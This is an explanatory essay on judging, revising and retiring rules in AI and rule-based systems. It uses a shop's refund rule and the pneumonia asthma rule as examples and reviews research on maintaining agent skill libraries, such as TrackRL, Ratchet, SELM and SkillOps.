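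COMPOSER avoids both mistakes by measuring each rule's utility against the rules already in use. It records where a candidate rule would have applied, without letting the rule affect the search, and calculates how much searching the rule would have avoided. After adopting the best candidate, it discards its measurements for the others because they were made before the planner included the new rule. This takes more computation, since the planner has to match the candidates' conditions without benefiting from them.

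The same thing can happen to payments if one rule pays $10 to every customer whose parcel arrives more than a week late, and another pays $10 to every customer who rightly complains of such a delay. For a customer who complains, either rule alone pays the correct amount, but together they pay $20. Removing either one corrects the payment, so by Markovitch and Scott's definition each rule is harmful while the other is in use. If the shop removes both, the customer gets nothing. The combination causes the harm, so an assessment of one rule holds only for the set of rules it was tested in.

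### Right on average and wrong for a few

R's utility of 799 milliseconds per request does not measure whether its answers are right. Over 1,000 requests, R saves 799 seconds of computing time and wrongly refuses ten customers with faulty items whom the model would have refunded. The shop saves about 80 seconds for each wrong refusal. A system that ranked rules by utility alone would keep R ahead of almost any other rule.

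Accuracy is a better measure, but it counts every mistake equally. Suppose one rule wrongly refuses ten refunds of $200 each, and another wrongly approves fifteen refunds of $5 each. The second rule makes more mistakes, but they cost the shop $75, while the first rule's mistakes cost its customers $2,000. To judge harm, the shop has to know how much each mistake costs and who pays.

An average also doesn't show who is affected. Gratch and DeJong note that a planner with higher utility need not solve any particular problem faster, as long as its expected cost is lower over the whole mix of problems. That is reasonable for a planner because the same user gets the losses and the gains. At the refund desk, each request comes from a different person, so the customer with the dead screen gets nothing from the shop's 170 correct refusals.

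R is right in 85% of the cases it covers and in none of those that involve faulty items. By the definition above, R therefore harms people with faulty items compared with the model, even if its average gain over having no rule is positive. If groups could be chosen after looking at the mistakes, every imperfect rule would count as harmful, because one could always pick exactly the people it gets wrong. This is much less of a problem for groups chosen for an independent reason, such as owners of faulty goods, whom the shop singles out in its own policy. A shop can list such groups before it tests a rule.

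A positive average also does not settle whether the harm is acceptable. If the shop cannot afford to run the model on every request, it might keep R and let people with faulty items appeal. That is a judgement about fairness and cost, which a measurement of harm can only inform.

### The asthma rule

A well-known case from medicine shows that a rule can be accurate for every group in the data and still be dangerous. In the 1990s, researchers investigated whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to treat in hospital and which at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper et al., 1997) used the records of 9,847 hospital patients to build eight models that predicted survival from a patient's condition on arrival, then tested them on another 4,352 patients. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most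 likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a rule learner that produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule by sending them home would have denied them the treatment that kept them alive.

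Testing on past data couldn't reveal the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die in hospital. The rule predicts a risk of 5% for asthmatic patients. In records held out to test it, about 5% of asthmatic patients also died, because the same hospitals treated them in the same way. Deleting the rule would make the predictions less accurate. With ten times as many records, researchers could estimate the 5% more precisely, but they still couldn't estimate the 20%, because every patient in the records was treated in hospital.

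The rule correctly predicts how likely an asthmatic patient is to die under the usual treatment, but the doctors needed to know how likely the patient would be to die if they changed the treatment. If they sent 100 such patients home, 20 would die instead of 5. A prediction score doesn't measure this harm, because that requires comparing what happens to patients when doctors follow the rule with what happens when they don't.

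People caught the mistake because the rule was readable and they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The most accurate models in the research were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern from the same data. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers decided against using the networks on patients, partly because nobody could tell what other such patterns they contained. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on pneumonia data, it again treated asthma as lowering the risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons.

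### A rule that hides its own mistakes

If a hospital had followed the asthma rule and kept track of the patients it sent home, deaths among them would eventually have appeared in its records. Some rules keep the evidence of their harm out of the records. Suppose the shop has switched the model off and, following R, refuses to refund an opened, late item with a dead screen. The customer doesn't send the item in, so no clerk examines it, and the record shows only a refusal. Other customers hear that the shop doesn't refund late returns and stop asking. The next batch of records contains fewer faulty items than the last, so R appears to be working better.

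The problem gets worse if the shop trains a new model on those records and treats past decisions as correct. The new model learns to refuse late, opened items whether or not they are faulty. R now agrees with its source on all of these items, so the errors it introduced are now classed as inherited.

Soar has a milder version of the same problem. Tambe and Rosenbloom's *On the Masking Effect* shows that when a chunk supplies an answer, Soar can miss a better solution that the original reasoning would have found. For example, a chunk that supplies a usable route can keep a planner from finding a shorter one, because there is no failure to trigger another search.

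R is still harmful here, because harm depends on what would have happened under the alternative, whether or not anybody records it. The shop can't measure that harm from its ordinary records, so it has to create the missing data, for example by sending a random 1 in 20 of R's cases to a clerk who asks about faults and checks delivery dates. For every 1,000 requests, the clerk would review about ten and find one late delivery on average. The clerk would find a faulty item only about once in 2,000 requests, and by then R would have wrongly refused about 19 other requests about faulty items.

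## Revising a rule instead of withdrawing it

R gives the right answer in most cases, so a manager who finds that it refuses faulty items may want to revise it instead of switching it off. Revising a rule means changing its conditions, conclusion or priority while keeping it in use. The shop first has to identify which rule to change, which is hard when several rules contributed to a wrong answer.

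### Finding the faulty rule

Suppose the shop still uses the three clauses behind R:

```
refuse(A) :- late(A), unsellable(A).
late(A) :- days(A, D), D > 30.
unsellable(A) :- opened(A).
```

The program wrongly refuses request 18, for an opened item with a dead screen that the customer bought 45 days ago. All three clauses contributed to the refusal.

Ehud Shapiro's method for such cases, contradiction backtracing, relies on an oracle, a person or program that can determine whether a statement is true. The method starts at the wrong conclusion and queries the oracle about the intermediate conclusions that led to it. If one is false, the method moves to the clause that produced it and repeats the queries there. If they are all true, the current clause has led from true premises to a false conclusion, so that clause is wrong.

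For request 18, the program asks the manager whether the return is late and whether the item is impossible to sell as new. The manager says yes to both, so the clause for `refuse` is at fault.

One of the 20 late deliveries is an opened item that the customer bought 45 days ago and received 20 days ago. The program refuses it in the same way, but this time the manager says the return is not late. The program then checks the clause for `late` and finds that its conditions hold, because the purchase was more than 30 days ago, so the clause itself is wrong. The two derivations look identical, and only the manager's answers show that they need different repairs.

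*An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (Shapiro, 1981) presented the Model Inference System, which learns logical theories by proposing clauses and discarding those that the facts refute. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva) describes two orders in which Shapiro suggested asking whether each step of a derivation is correct. Single stepping works from the bottom up and stops at the first incorrect step. Everything below that step is correct, so its clause must be faulty. Divide-and-query is more efficient because it starts in the middle. If every answer halves the number of suspect steps, ten questions are enough for about 1,000 steps.

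The choice of oracle determines which errors the method can find. The refund model would approve request 18, so it could help locate the missing condition about faults. But it also counts the 30 days from the purchase date, so it would confirm the refusal in the late-delivery case, leaving no contradiction to trace.

Sometimes nobody can judge the intermediate conclusions. The shop could then write an integrity constraint, a clause that forbids a combination:

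```
false :- refuse(A), defective(A).
```

Together with the facts of request 18, this proves that at least one clause or fact is wrong, but not which one. The textbook section *Proving by Contradiction* applies the same reasoning to electrical wiring, where a wrong prediction about a light implies that at least one switch, light or circuit breaker is broken.

Compiling rules makes it harder to find which clause is at fault. R combines three clauses into one step, so backtracing can attribute a fault only to R as a whole. A team that runs R for speed should therefore keep the original clauses.

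Blaming the step where a failure appears can lead to repairing the wrong step. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents repeatedly revised the software of a simulated kitchen robot. When the arm stopped short of an object, the system reported that the gripper had made no contact. The agents then worked on the grasping skill, although the fault was in the movement before it. Wang recommends checking whether a step could have succeeded from its starting position and, if not, blaming an earlier step.

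### Choosing a repair

Theory revision automatically corrects an existing set of rules using examples. There are four basic repairs. If the rules cause too many refusals, it can add a condition to a clause or delete a clause. If they cause too few, it can remove a condition from a clause or add a new clause.

Bradley Richards and Raymond Mooney built FORTE, a system that makes such repairs to logic programs. It uses the examples the program gets wrong to find places where a change might help, and calculates how much a change at each place could improve accuracy at most. Starting with the most promising place, it tries the possible repairs and adopts the one that most improves accuracy on the examples. It repeats this process until no repair helps. Richards and Mooney used FORTE to debug Prolog programs written by students and to correct a model of part of the Space Shuttle's control system.

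At the refund desk, R and its default rule disagree with the model on 20 of 1,000 requests. Ten are the faulty items that R refuses. Suppose the other ten, which only the model refuses, are all the clearance items in the sample, and that the model approves all 100 requests for late, unopened items. The repairs then compare as follows:

| Change | Disagreements with the model |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
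| Delete R | 200 |
| Drop `opened` from R | 120 |
| Add `not defective` to R | 10 |
| Add a rule that refuses clearance items | 10 |

The last two repairs tie. Whichever the system adopts first, it adopts the other in the next round and reaches zero disagreements. Deleting R is by far the worst choice here because no other rule would produce its 190 agreed refusals.

This test measures only how well the repaired rules fit the examples. An exception for ten order numbers would score as well as the exception `not defective`, so RuleChef's patch loop also checks held-out cases.

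### Agreement with the source is not enough

With `not defective` added, R applies to 190 requests and always agrees with the model. It still makes the 20 errors it inherited from the model, so it is correct on 89.5% of those requests. Correcting the errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as the courier's delivery dates, customers' complaints or the manager's review.

Suppose the manager uses the delivery dates to change `late`, so that the 30 days start when the parcel arrives. R now applies to 170 requests and is right every time. But if the shop sends every request R doesn't cover to the model, the model refuses the 20 requests with late deliveries, so those customers are no better off. The shop also needs a rule that approves those requests before they reach the model.

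Together the two rules decide 190 requests correctly, but they agree with the model on only 170 of them, so their fidelity falls from 100% to 89.5%. A system that revises rules to maximise fidelity would reverse the manager's correction. Anyone who corrects an inherited error therefore also has to replace the model's answers in the test set, at least for the affected cases.

### Exceptions attached to rules

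Paul Compton and colleagues developed ripple-down rules, a method in which experts correct a system while using it. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the expert attaches an exception to it and leaves the existing rules unchanged. The exception applies only when the original rule does.

Each rule is stored with the case that prompted it. If R came from request 17 and gives the wrong answer for request 18, the system shows the clerk how the two requests differ. The clerk picks the difference that matters, the dead screen, and gives the right decision:

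- Refuse if the item is opened and late.
  - Except: approve if the item is defective.
    - Except: refuse if the customer caused the damage.

The clerk added the last line after a customer had dropped a phone. Every exception must contain a condition that the stored case doesn't meet, so it can't change the answer for that case. Versions that allow several conclusions per case check a new rule against all the stored cases it might affect, and the expert adds conditions until those cases get the right answers.

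Exceptions to exceptions are an older idea. In *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, Sammut describes THOTH, Steven Vere's program, which learned them from examples. In one exercise, THOTH had to separate four arrangements of blocks from four others. Its first description, any object on a green cube, also fitted three of the four it was meant to exclude. THOTH then excluded blue objects on top, but this ruled out a correct arrangement with a blue pyramid, so it added an exception for pyramids. THOTH worked out these conditions itself, whereas in Compton's method an expert chooses them.

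Ripple-down rules are best known for their use in chemical pathology laboratories, where they add comments to patients' test results. In 2006, Compton and colleagues reported that one laboratory had added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, during which the system interpreted about 6 million cases. That is roughly one new rule for every 375 cases. The figures show that pathologists could maintain a very large set of rules as part of their ordinary work, but not whether patients benefited.

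The method protects old answers but can require repeated fixes. If the shop has ten refusal rules and none accounts for faults, the clerk has to add the same exception ten times, each time after a wrong refusal. The check also covers only stored cases, so a new exception could change the answer for a kind of request that nobody has stored, without any warning.

### Minimal change

The idea that a correction should disturb as little as possible has a formal counterpart in logic. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision in 1985. They represent what someone believes as a set of statements, *K*, that includes everything the statements imply. To revise *K* by a new statement *p*, one first gives up enough of *K* for it to no longer imply that *p* is false. This step is called contraction, written ÷. One then adds *p* and everything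 that now follows:

*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Under the principle of minimal change, the first step should remove no more than necessary. If *p* doesn't contradict *K*, nothing has to be removed.

Suppose the shop believes that it should refuse every opened, late item, and that request 18 is for such an item. It then learns that it should approve request 18. It has to give up either the rule or its belief that the item is opened and late. Logic alone doesn't determine which, so the theory also ranks beliefs by how unwilling someone is to give them up. The shop has the item on the counter and a dated receipt, so it keeps its belief about the item and gives up the rule.

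The rule implies that the shop should refuse every opened, late item, including those in requests 17, 18 and 19. Only the conclusion about request 18 has to be withdrawn, so one of the smallest possible changes is to keep R for every request except that one. This is no better than an exception for an order number. Adding `not defective` is the better repair because it also withdraws the refusals for every other faulty item. Counting lost conclusions is therefore a poor way to judge a correction when many of those conclusions are wrong for the same reason.

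Sometimes no rule needs to change. If R already includes `not defective` and a clerk forgot to record the dead screen, adding that fact is enough to withdraw the refusal. Truth maintenance systems automate such corrections. *An Assumption Based TMS* describes them as recording the justification for every inference and removing a contradiction by finding and adding a missing justification.

Minimal change suits R because the reason behind the rule is sound and it only lacks an exception. Opened items are hard to resell, and the shop is entitled to a deadline. Minimal change suits the asthma rule badly, because asthmatic patients had a low death rate only as a result of intensive care, and no exception makes asthma itself a good reason to send somebody home. A hospital could add "unless the asthma is severe" and stop sending the sickest asthmatic patients home, but the rule would still treat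 mild asthma as protection against pneumonia. Small corrections could even make such a rule harder to notice, because they remove the worst cases and leave the rest.

A small change is easier to test and reverse than a complete replacement, which can introduce mistakes of its own. This favors the smaller of two repairs when both remove the bad reason, but it doesn't justify keeping that reason.

### When patches accumulate

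Wang's robot experiment shows that revision can continue for a long time without solving the problem. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. Over 123 rounds, coding agents revised the robot's skills, and every change had to pass tests in simulation before the robot used it. The system accepted 57 changes, 51 of them to perception. The robot failed all 486 completed attempts at the fridge task.

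The robot's image models could find shelves but couldn't reliably identify the top one. The agents tried to identify it in code, using geometric rules about recesses, edges and hidden boundaries. The skill for finding such regions grew to 3,056 lines and 33 adjustable thresholds, and it relied on another skill with 5,032 lines and 48 thresholds. According to Wang, the agents added a rule after each new failure but never removed one in response.

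The rules fitted particular views of the fridge. The agents tried 27 times to repair two recorded failures of the top-shelf step. Every attempt fixed the same failure and left the other unfixed. In round 36, a repair passed every test, but the problem returned once the robot's programs and viewpoints had changed. Qwen2.5-VL, a model trained on both images and text, located the top shelf in all four recorded views that Wang gave it. The agents eventually installed models of this type after a human suggested it, but none of the robot's skills ever called them.

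Weak tests let useless changes through. Between rounds 40 and 65, the system accepted 22 changes that had neither improved nor worsened results on new scenes. When Wang's system repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new versions had given different results, 16 of the differences did not recur.

Repairs to later steps also could not have helped much, because only 2.7% of the fridge attempts in the later part of the experiment got through the first four steps. Raising the fifth step's success rate from 50% to 90% would have raised overall success by only about 1.1 percentage points (0.027 × 0.4), even if every later step always worked.

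This was a single run without a control group, and people changed the agents' model and repaired the testing software during it, so it can't show that patching caused the failure. The growth looks more like a symptom, because the agents could add conditions indefinitely but had no way to express the one they needed. The refund desk would have the same problem if it tried to spare customers who had been in hospital by adding conditions about days, price and postcode until it got the known cases right.

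Every patch also needs a test, which can take a lot of work outside ordinary software. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that testing a robot program means running it on a robot or in a simulator, and that the test's verdict may be wrong. In one benchmark they cite, the best of 13 automatic judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at telling successful actions from failed ones, where guessing would give 0.5.

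A failure can be a reason to relax or remove a condition in a rule, not only to add one. In *RoboRSI* (2026), a robot skill for pressing a bell rejected a bell whose outline reached the edge of the camera image. A revision relaxed that check and added others on the arm's movement. The robot then succeeded in three out of three trials, up from one out of three, though three trials are very few.

*SkillNEO* (2026) reports similar restraint on a larger scale. It changed the skills for 41 of 86 tasks by inserting about 4,900 lines and deleting about 3,300, so their total length grew by only 1.5%. The main instruction files shrank by an average of 35 lines per task, while the supporting scripts grew. *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026) likewise moves parts of a skill into programs so that a model has less text to read.

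A team can also limit growth directly. On three of its benchmarks, *HexaShell* (2026) limits each robot skill to 45 lines and marks each claim with its evidence, such as the number of runs in which it was observed. A reader can then see which lines rest on a single run. In *SkillFlow* (2026), every patch lists the files it deletes as well as those it adds or changes, so a history with no deletions is easy to spot.

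*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the revision histories of 3,159 skills in 856 software repositories. In tests with working agents, loading a skill's text increased token use by 37% to 57%, but the study detected no further increase from revising the skill. For ordinary revisions, contradictory or unreadable instructions may therefore be a bigger concern than extra length.

### Repairing a library of skills

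*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that checks a whole library of skills between tasks. For each skill, it records what the skill requires, does and produces, how to check the result, and its known failures. The system repairs skills that often fail or depend on risky ones, merges duplicates, adds missing checks, inserts converters between skills whose inputs and outputs don't match, and retires duplicates that are rarely useful.

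Song and colleagues tested it on 185 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A task counted as solved if the planned actions exactly matched the reference answer. They then removed parts of the system:

| Version | Success with 200 skills | Success with 1,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Without repair | 55.9% | 56.5% |
| Without retirement | 73.2% | 73.8% |
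| Without any maintenance between tasks | 71.9% | 72.4% |

Repair appears to be worth almost 24 points and retirement about 6. But removing repair did the same harm in both libraries, even though the library of 200 contained no deliberately damaged skills and Song and colleagues list half of the 1,000 as damaged copies. If the figures measured the value of repairing damaged skills, removing repair should have done much more harm in the larger library.

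Removing repair alone also did more harm than removing all maintenance between tasks, possibly because the system also uses repair during tasks. The 24 points may therefore mostly reflect recovery from failures as they happen. When Song and colleagues gave the maintained library of 200 skills to seven other agents, the agents' success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points.

The released version of the system restores a missing script or reference file by copying it from another skill with the same text. This can repair a broken package, but it couldn't add the condition about faulty items that R needs, because an exact copy of R would lack it too. The results are therefore better evidence that the system can do routine maintenance of skill files than that it can automatically correct wrong rules.

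### When revision is the better choice

Revising a rule makes sense only if the reason behind it is still good once the known errors are set aside. R meets this condition and the asthma rule doesn't. If nobody can state the reason for a rule, as is common when the rule came from fitting examples, the shop has to find a reason before it can judge whether an exception is enough.

The wrong cases must also share a feature that separates them from the right ones, and that feature must be recorded for new cases. A dead screen can be used if the clerk asks about faults, but a hospital stay can't be used until the shop has a field for it. Without such a feature, the options are to add patches that fit only old cases or to send the whole group back to a slower reasoner.

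Then the shop needs evidence that the repair works. The usual test requires 60 cases without a mistake, and here they would all have to be faulty, opened, late items. Only ten in every 1,000 requests fit that description, so collecting 60 would take about 6,000 requests. The shop can use made-up requests to confirm within minutes that the code handles `defective` correctly, but not that clerks fill in the field.

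Finally, the rule has to reach a point where it needs no more corrections. If new exceptions mostly concern new situations, the rule may just be applying to more kinds of cases, as in the pathology laboratory. If they keep arising in the same situation, or fixing one case keeps breaking another, the rule probably lacks a concept that adding conditions can't replace. While the shop looks for a repair, it can send the requests that R covers back to the model.

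## When a rule should be retired

Once the shop has sent R's requests back to the model, it has to decide whether R should ever return. A rule can be retired because it does harm, because the system no longer needs it, or because it no longer applies to any case. Each reason needs different evidence, and a test that works for one can give the wrong answer for another.

Most recent studies of retirement concern skills. The grounds carry over to symbolic rules with some changes:

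| Ground | A written skill | A symbolic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The model does worse with the skill than without it | The rule does worse than whatever would decide its cases instead |
| Redundancy | The model does as well without reading the skill | Another rule already gives the same answers |
| Disuse | The agent no longer selects the skill | No case meets the rule's conditions |

Redundancy is the reason for retirement that differs most between an agent's skills and a rule like R. An agent has to process the text of every skill it reads, so a skill it has mastered only adds text to process. R saves the shop a call to the model, so the shop has no reason to retire R just because the model would have given the same answer.

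### Withholding skills at random

An agent's ordinary records don't show whether a skill helps. If the agent loads a skill mainly for difficult complaints, it will fail more often with the skill than without it, even if the skill is useful. If it loads three skills and succeeds, the records don't show which of them helped.

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both problems by withholding skills at random. Their system, TrackRL, manages a library of skills while a small language model learns by trial and error. The model attempts each task eight times. For most attempts, TrackRL decides at random, independently for each skill it has selected, whether to put that skill in the prompt. Because the attempts share a task, its difficulty can't explain a difference between attempts with a skill and attempts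 without it. Because each skill is chosen independently, the other skills don't systematically favour either side of the comparison.

For one skill and one task, the comparison is

*d* = (successes with the skill / attempts with it) − (successes without it / attempts without it).

If the model succeeds in 1 of 4 attempts with the skill and 2 of 4 without it, *d* is −0.25. TrackRL averages these differences over many tasks, giving more weight to even splits, to get the skill's effect, *u*. It also calculates a standard error, SE, which measures how much *u* is likely to be off by chance. After at least ten comparisons, it removes the skill as harmful if

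*u* + λ × SE < 0.

The left side is the upper confidence bound, roughly the most favourable effect that still fits the data. A larger multiplier λ demands more evidence. With λ at 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the same estimated harm can lead to either decision:

| Estimated effect | Standard error | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0.03 | −0.031 | remove |
| −0.08 | 0.06 | +0.019 | keep |

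Zhu and colleagues set λ to 2, which is slightly stricter but gives the same two decisions.

A small standard error requires many attempts. If half of all attempts succeed and the eight attempts in each comparison split evenly, it takes about 35 comparisons to reach 0.06 and about 139 to reach 0.03. TrackRL also reduces the weight of old comparisons by 2% at each training step, because the model keeps changing. A skill with one comparison per step therefore never has more evidence than 50 full-weight comparisons would give, and its standard error stays near 0.05. With λ at 2, a steady loss of 8 percentage points would usually not be enough to remove it.

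Zhu and colleagues tested TrackRL on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks that Song and colleagues also used. Starting from an untrained base model, TrackRL reached a success rate of 78.1% in familiar rooms, compared with 62.1% for SkillRL, which never removes a skill, and 58.6% for the same training without skills. When they stopped TrackRL from removing skills, its rate was 71.9%, but with only 128 games per test, that difference from 78.1% could be chance. The difference was much larger when they tested the models without the skill library. The model trained with skill removal then succeeded 72.7% of the time, and the model trained without it 53.1%. They suggest that a model that keeps all its skills comes to rely on them.

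Removals for harm contributed little to these results. Zhu and colleagues describe them as rare and don't count them separately. In a run that began with a model already trained on demonstrations, TrackRL deleted 9 skills as harmful or duplicated, retired 33 as mastered and kept 212, so at most 9 of the 254 skills were deleted as harmful. This could mean that few skills did harm or that the test seldom had enough evidence. The run that began with the untrained model had 497 deletions, mostly because the library was full. When the library is full, TrackRL discards skills with an estimated effect of zero or less, without requiring confidence that they do harm.

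R and the model can each produce an answer to the same request, and a manager can judge both answers, so the shop doesn't need to withhold R at random to test it. Random withholding is necessary when only one outcome can be observed, as it was for each pneumonia patient.

### A score without a baseline

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, use a simpler test. In their system, Claude Opus 4.7 writes skills based on its failures, chooses at most one skill per task, and retires those that do badly. A shorter version of the work, *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), gives that name to the silent decline of a library as unchecked skills accumulate. Each skill gets a score:

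score = (successes − failures) / trials,

where a trial is any task on which the agent used the skill. Ratchet retires a skill that has had at least 100 trials and scores −0.10 or lower. It also limits the library to 50 active skills and drops the lowest-scoring one to make room for a new one.

The main test used 100 short programming problems that the model didn't solve reliably, 40 of them held out. The table gives the change in the success rate on the held-out problems between the first ten and the last ten of 100 rounds, averaged over three runs:

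| Version | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Complete system | +32.8 |
| No skills used | +0.2 |
| Skills chosen by automatic search alone | +7.7 |
| No guidance on how to write skills | +18.7 |
| Up to 100 active skills | +31.7 |
| Hasty retirement | −1.9 |

The hasty version retired a skill after only 20 trials if its score was zero or lower. It ended with 2 active skills and 51 retired ones, while the complete system ended with 50 active and 89 retired. The hasty version's success rate fell slightly in all three runs, by 0.5 to 2.7 points, whereas the other versions improved by larger amounts.

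Zhang and colleagues blame the small number of trials, and a calculation supports their explanation. Suppose a skill leads to success 55% of the time, more than twice the model's 26% without skills. The hasty rule has a 41% chance of retiring that skill at its first check, while the ordinary rule has about a 3% chance.

But the hasty version changed both the threshold and the number of trials, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The results show that bad retirement can ruin a library, but because no version switched off only retirement, we can't tell how much of the 32.8 points came from good retirement.

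A second test used real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The success rate rose from 65% to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. Peaks exaggerate progress, because the best of many noisy rounds will look good even without real improvement. On the programming problems, even the version without skills started at 28.3% and peaked at 37.5%.

Ratchet's score also has a more basic problem: it doesn't account for how well the model does without the skill. Ratchet retires any skill that scores −0.10 or lower, which means a success rate of 45% or less. It would therefore retire a skill that raises success from 26% to 40%, because the skill scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. It would keep a skill that lowers success from 90% to 50%, which scores zero.

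R would pass this test too, because it gets 170 requests right and 30 wrong, for a score of +0.70. But the model does better on the same requests.

### Testing the guarantee

In the paper's first version, of May 2026, Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that their system can't fall far below the model's performance without skills. They give this floor:

expected success ≥ baseline − (τ + ε + *C*δ).

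Here τ is the retirement threshold of 0.10. After 100 trials, a skill's estimated effect may still be wrong by up to ε, which is set at 0.20. The chance of a larger error is δ, or 0.001 per skill. *C* is the limit of 50 skills, so *C*δ is 0.05. The floor is therefore the baseline minus 0.35.

On the programming problems, the baseline was 0.258, so the guaranteed floor is −0.09. A success rate can't be negative, so this guarantee excludes no possible result. On the software faults, with a baseline of 0.65, the floor would be 0.30.

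The value of 0.20 for ε is correct for outcomes counted as 0 or 1, but Ratchet counts them as −1 or +1, which doubles the range and the possible error. With ε at 0.39, the floor is the baseline minus 0.54, or 0.11 on the software faults.

The proof also wrongly assumes that a skill's score estimates its effect compared with using no skill. In the example above, a skill that lowers success from 90% to 50% stays in the library. If the agent used it on every task, success would be 50%, below the minimum of 55% that the proof is supposed to guarantee. The proof doesn't cover new skills either, because it applies only to those that have already had 100 trials.

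These faults don't affect the improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured, but they mean the guarantee is no reason to expect the same safety elsewhere. The obvious fix is to replace the score with the difference between success with and without the skill on the same tasks, as TrackRL does.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, also score a skill without an unaided comparison. After each batch of tasks, their system updates the skill's utility:

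new utility = 0.6 × old utility + 0.4 × average reward on the tasks that used the skill.

SELM retires a skill if its utility falls below a set threshold. A useful skill's utility would drop from 0.8 to 0.17 after three batches of tasks that no skill could have solved. SELM also retires a skill if its confidence, a running count of a language model's votes for and against it, falls below zero.

As another safeguard, SELM compares the library's average score on separate tasks with and without each update, and keeps the update only if the score improves. On spreadsheet tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the full system scored 56.5%. Without this check, it scored 42.5%, slightly less than the 44.3% the model scored with no skills. Without the utility score, it scored 46.3%.

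SELM puts retired skills in a "graveyard", which prevents it from adding another skill with the same name. Removing the graveyard reduced accuracy to 50.4%. The same bad advice could still return under a new name, so TrackRL's approach is safer because it rejects new skills that closely resemble one it removed as harmful.

### When the model no longer needs a skill

A model may improve until it can do without a skill. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, examine how to recognise this. Some published methods retire a skill when its gain is close to zero, but two very different situations produce that result:

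| Situation | Success with the skill | Success without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has mastered the task | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| The task is hopeless for the model | 5% | 5% | 0 |

In the first row, the skill is redundant. In the second, neither the model nor the skill provides the ability the task needs. Wang and colleagues would keep that skill and mark it for repair, because retiring it as mastered would hide the missing ability. Removing a useless skill does not lower this model's current performance, but the skill may need only a correction, or it may help another model.

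More testing only makes it more certain that the gain is zero, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Wang and colleagues prove that any rule based only on a measure that is zero whenever the two success rates are equal must treat both rows alike.

Both situations are common. Wang and colleagues cite a test of 49 software-engineering skills, 39 of which produced no gain. For 24 of those, the model passed every task with or without the skill, and for the other 15, it failed some tasks but had the same success rate both ways. When they ran agents on benchmark tasks with skills found by automatic search, 77% of the paired attempts failed both ways and only 6% succeeded both ways.

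They propose to retire a skill based on the model's unaided score instead:

1. A language model writes a task based on the skill. The task states a goal but leaves out the knowledge that the skill provides.
2. The model that might lose the skill attempts the task three times without it.
3. A judge scores the attempts on the items that require the skill's knowledge.
4. If the average is at least 0.8, the skill is a candidate for retirement, provided that another model scores more than 0.1 higher with the skill than without it.

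Without the last condition, a high score might just mean that the task was easy. Only 52.6% of the tasks with unaided scores of 0.8 or more met that condition.

The audit covered 844 skills with tasks that met this condition. Here "mastered" means scoring at least 0.7 both with and without the skill, and "hopeless" means scoring below 0.4 both ways. For the model Qwen3.6-27B, the rules compared as follows:

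| Retire if | Share of all skills retired | Share of mastered skills retired | Share of hopeless skills retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain is below zero | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| Gain is zero or below | 25.0% | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| Gain is within 0.10 of zero | 27.8% | 61.3% | 57.5% |
| Unaided score is at least 0.8 | 26.4% | 77.1% | 0% |

With three other models, the third rule removed between 59% and 65% of the hopeless skills.

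The last row is zero by definition, since a skill with an unaided score of 0.8 can't count as hopeless. Wang and colleagues therefore also made each decision on one task and checked it on another. The gain rule then retired 45% of the hopeless skills and the unaided rule 14%, based on only 29 decisions. When they also required the model to score at least 0.7 with the skill, the gain rule retired 7%. A small gain is therefore useful evidence that a skill is redundant if the scores themselves are high.

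At least 39 of the 223 skills that the unaided rule retired still raised the model's score by 0.1 or more. Under this rule, a model that scores 0.85 alone and 0.97 with a skill counts as having mastered it, even though the skill prevents four fifths of the remaining mistakes. If each of those mistakes could injure a customer, the shop should keep the skill.

TrackRL requires both kinds of evidence before it retires a skill as mastered. The skill's estimated effect must be zero or less. The lower confidence bound on the model's success without the skill must also be at least 50%, and at least as high as the model's usual unaided success on that type of task. In the hardest type of household task, skills had no effect and the model succeeded only about a third of the time without them, so TrackRL retired none of them as mastered. It can still discard skills like these when the library is full,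 because it then considers only the estimated effect.

### How reliable the unaided score is

An unaided score depends heavily on which task the language model writes. Wang and colleagues found that the average over three runs had a reliability of 0.90 (1 is perfect) when they repeated the same task, but 0.41 when they wrote a second task for the same skill. They estimate that running three tasks once each would misclassify 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times.

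Neither rule was highly consistent in its decisions across two tasks for the same skill. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 for the unaided rule and 0.23 for the gain rule. Adding tasks helps most when a skill scores close to 0.8, where a small change in the score can reverse the decision.

Retirement decisions also vary between models. For 37% of the skills, at least one of four models passed the threshold and at least one didn't. A library that serves several models should therefore decide separately for each model whether to retire a skill, and keep the skill's file.

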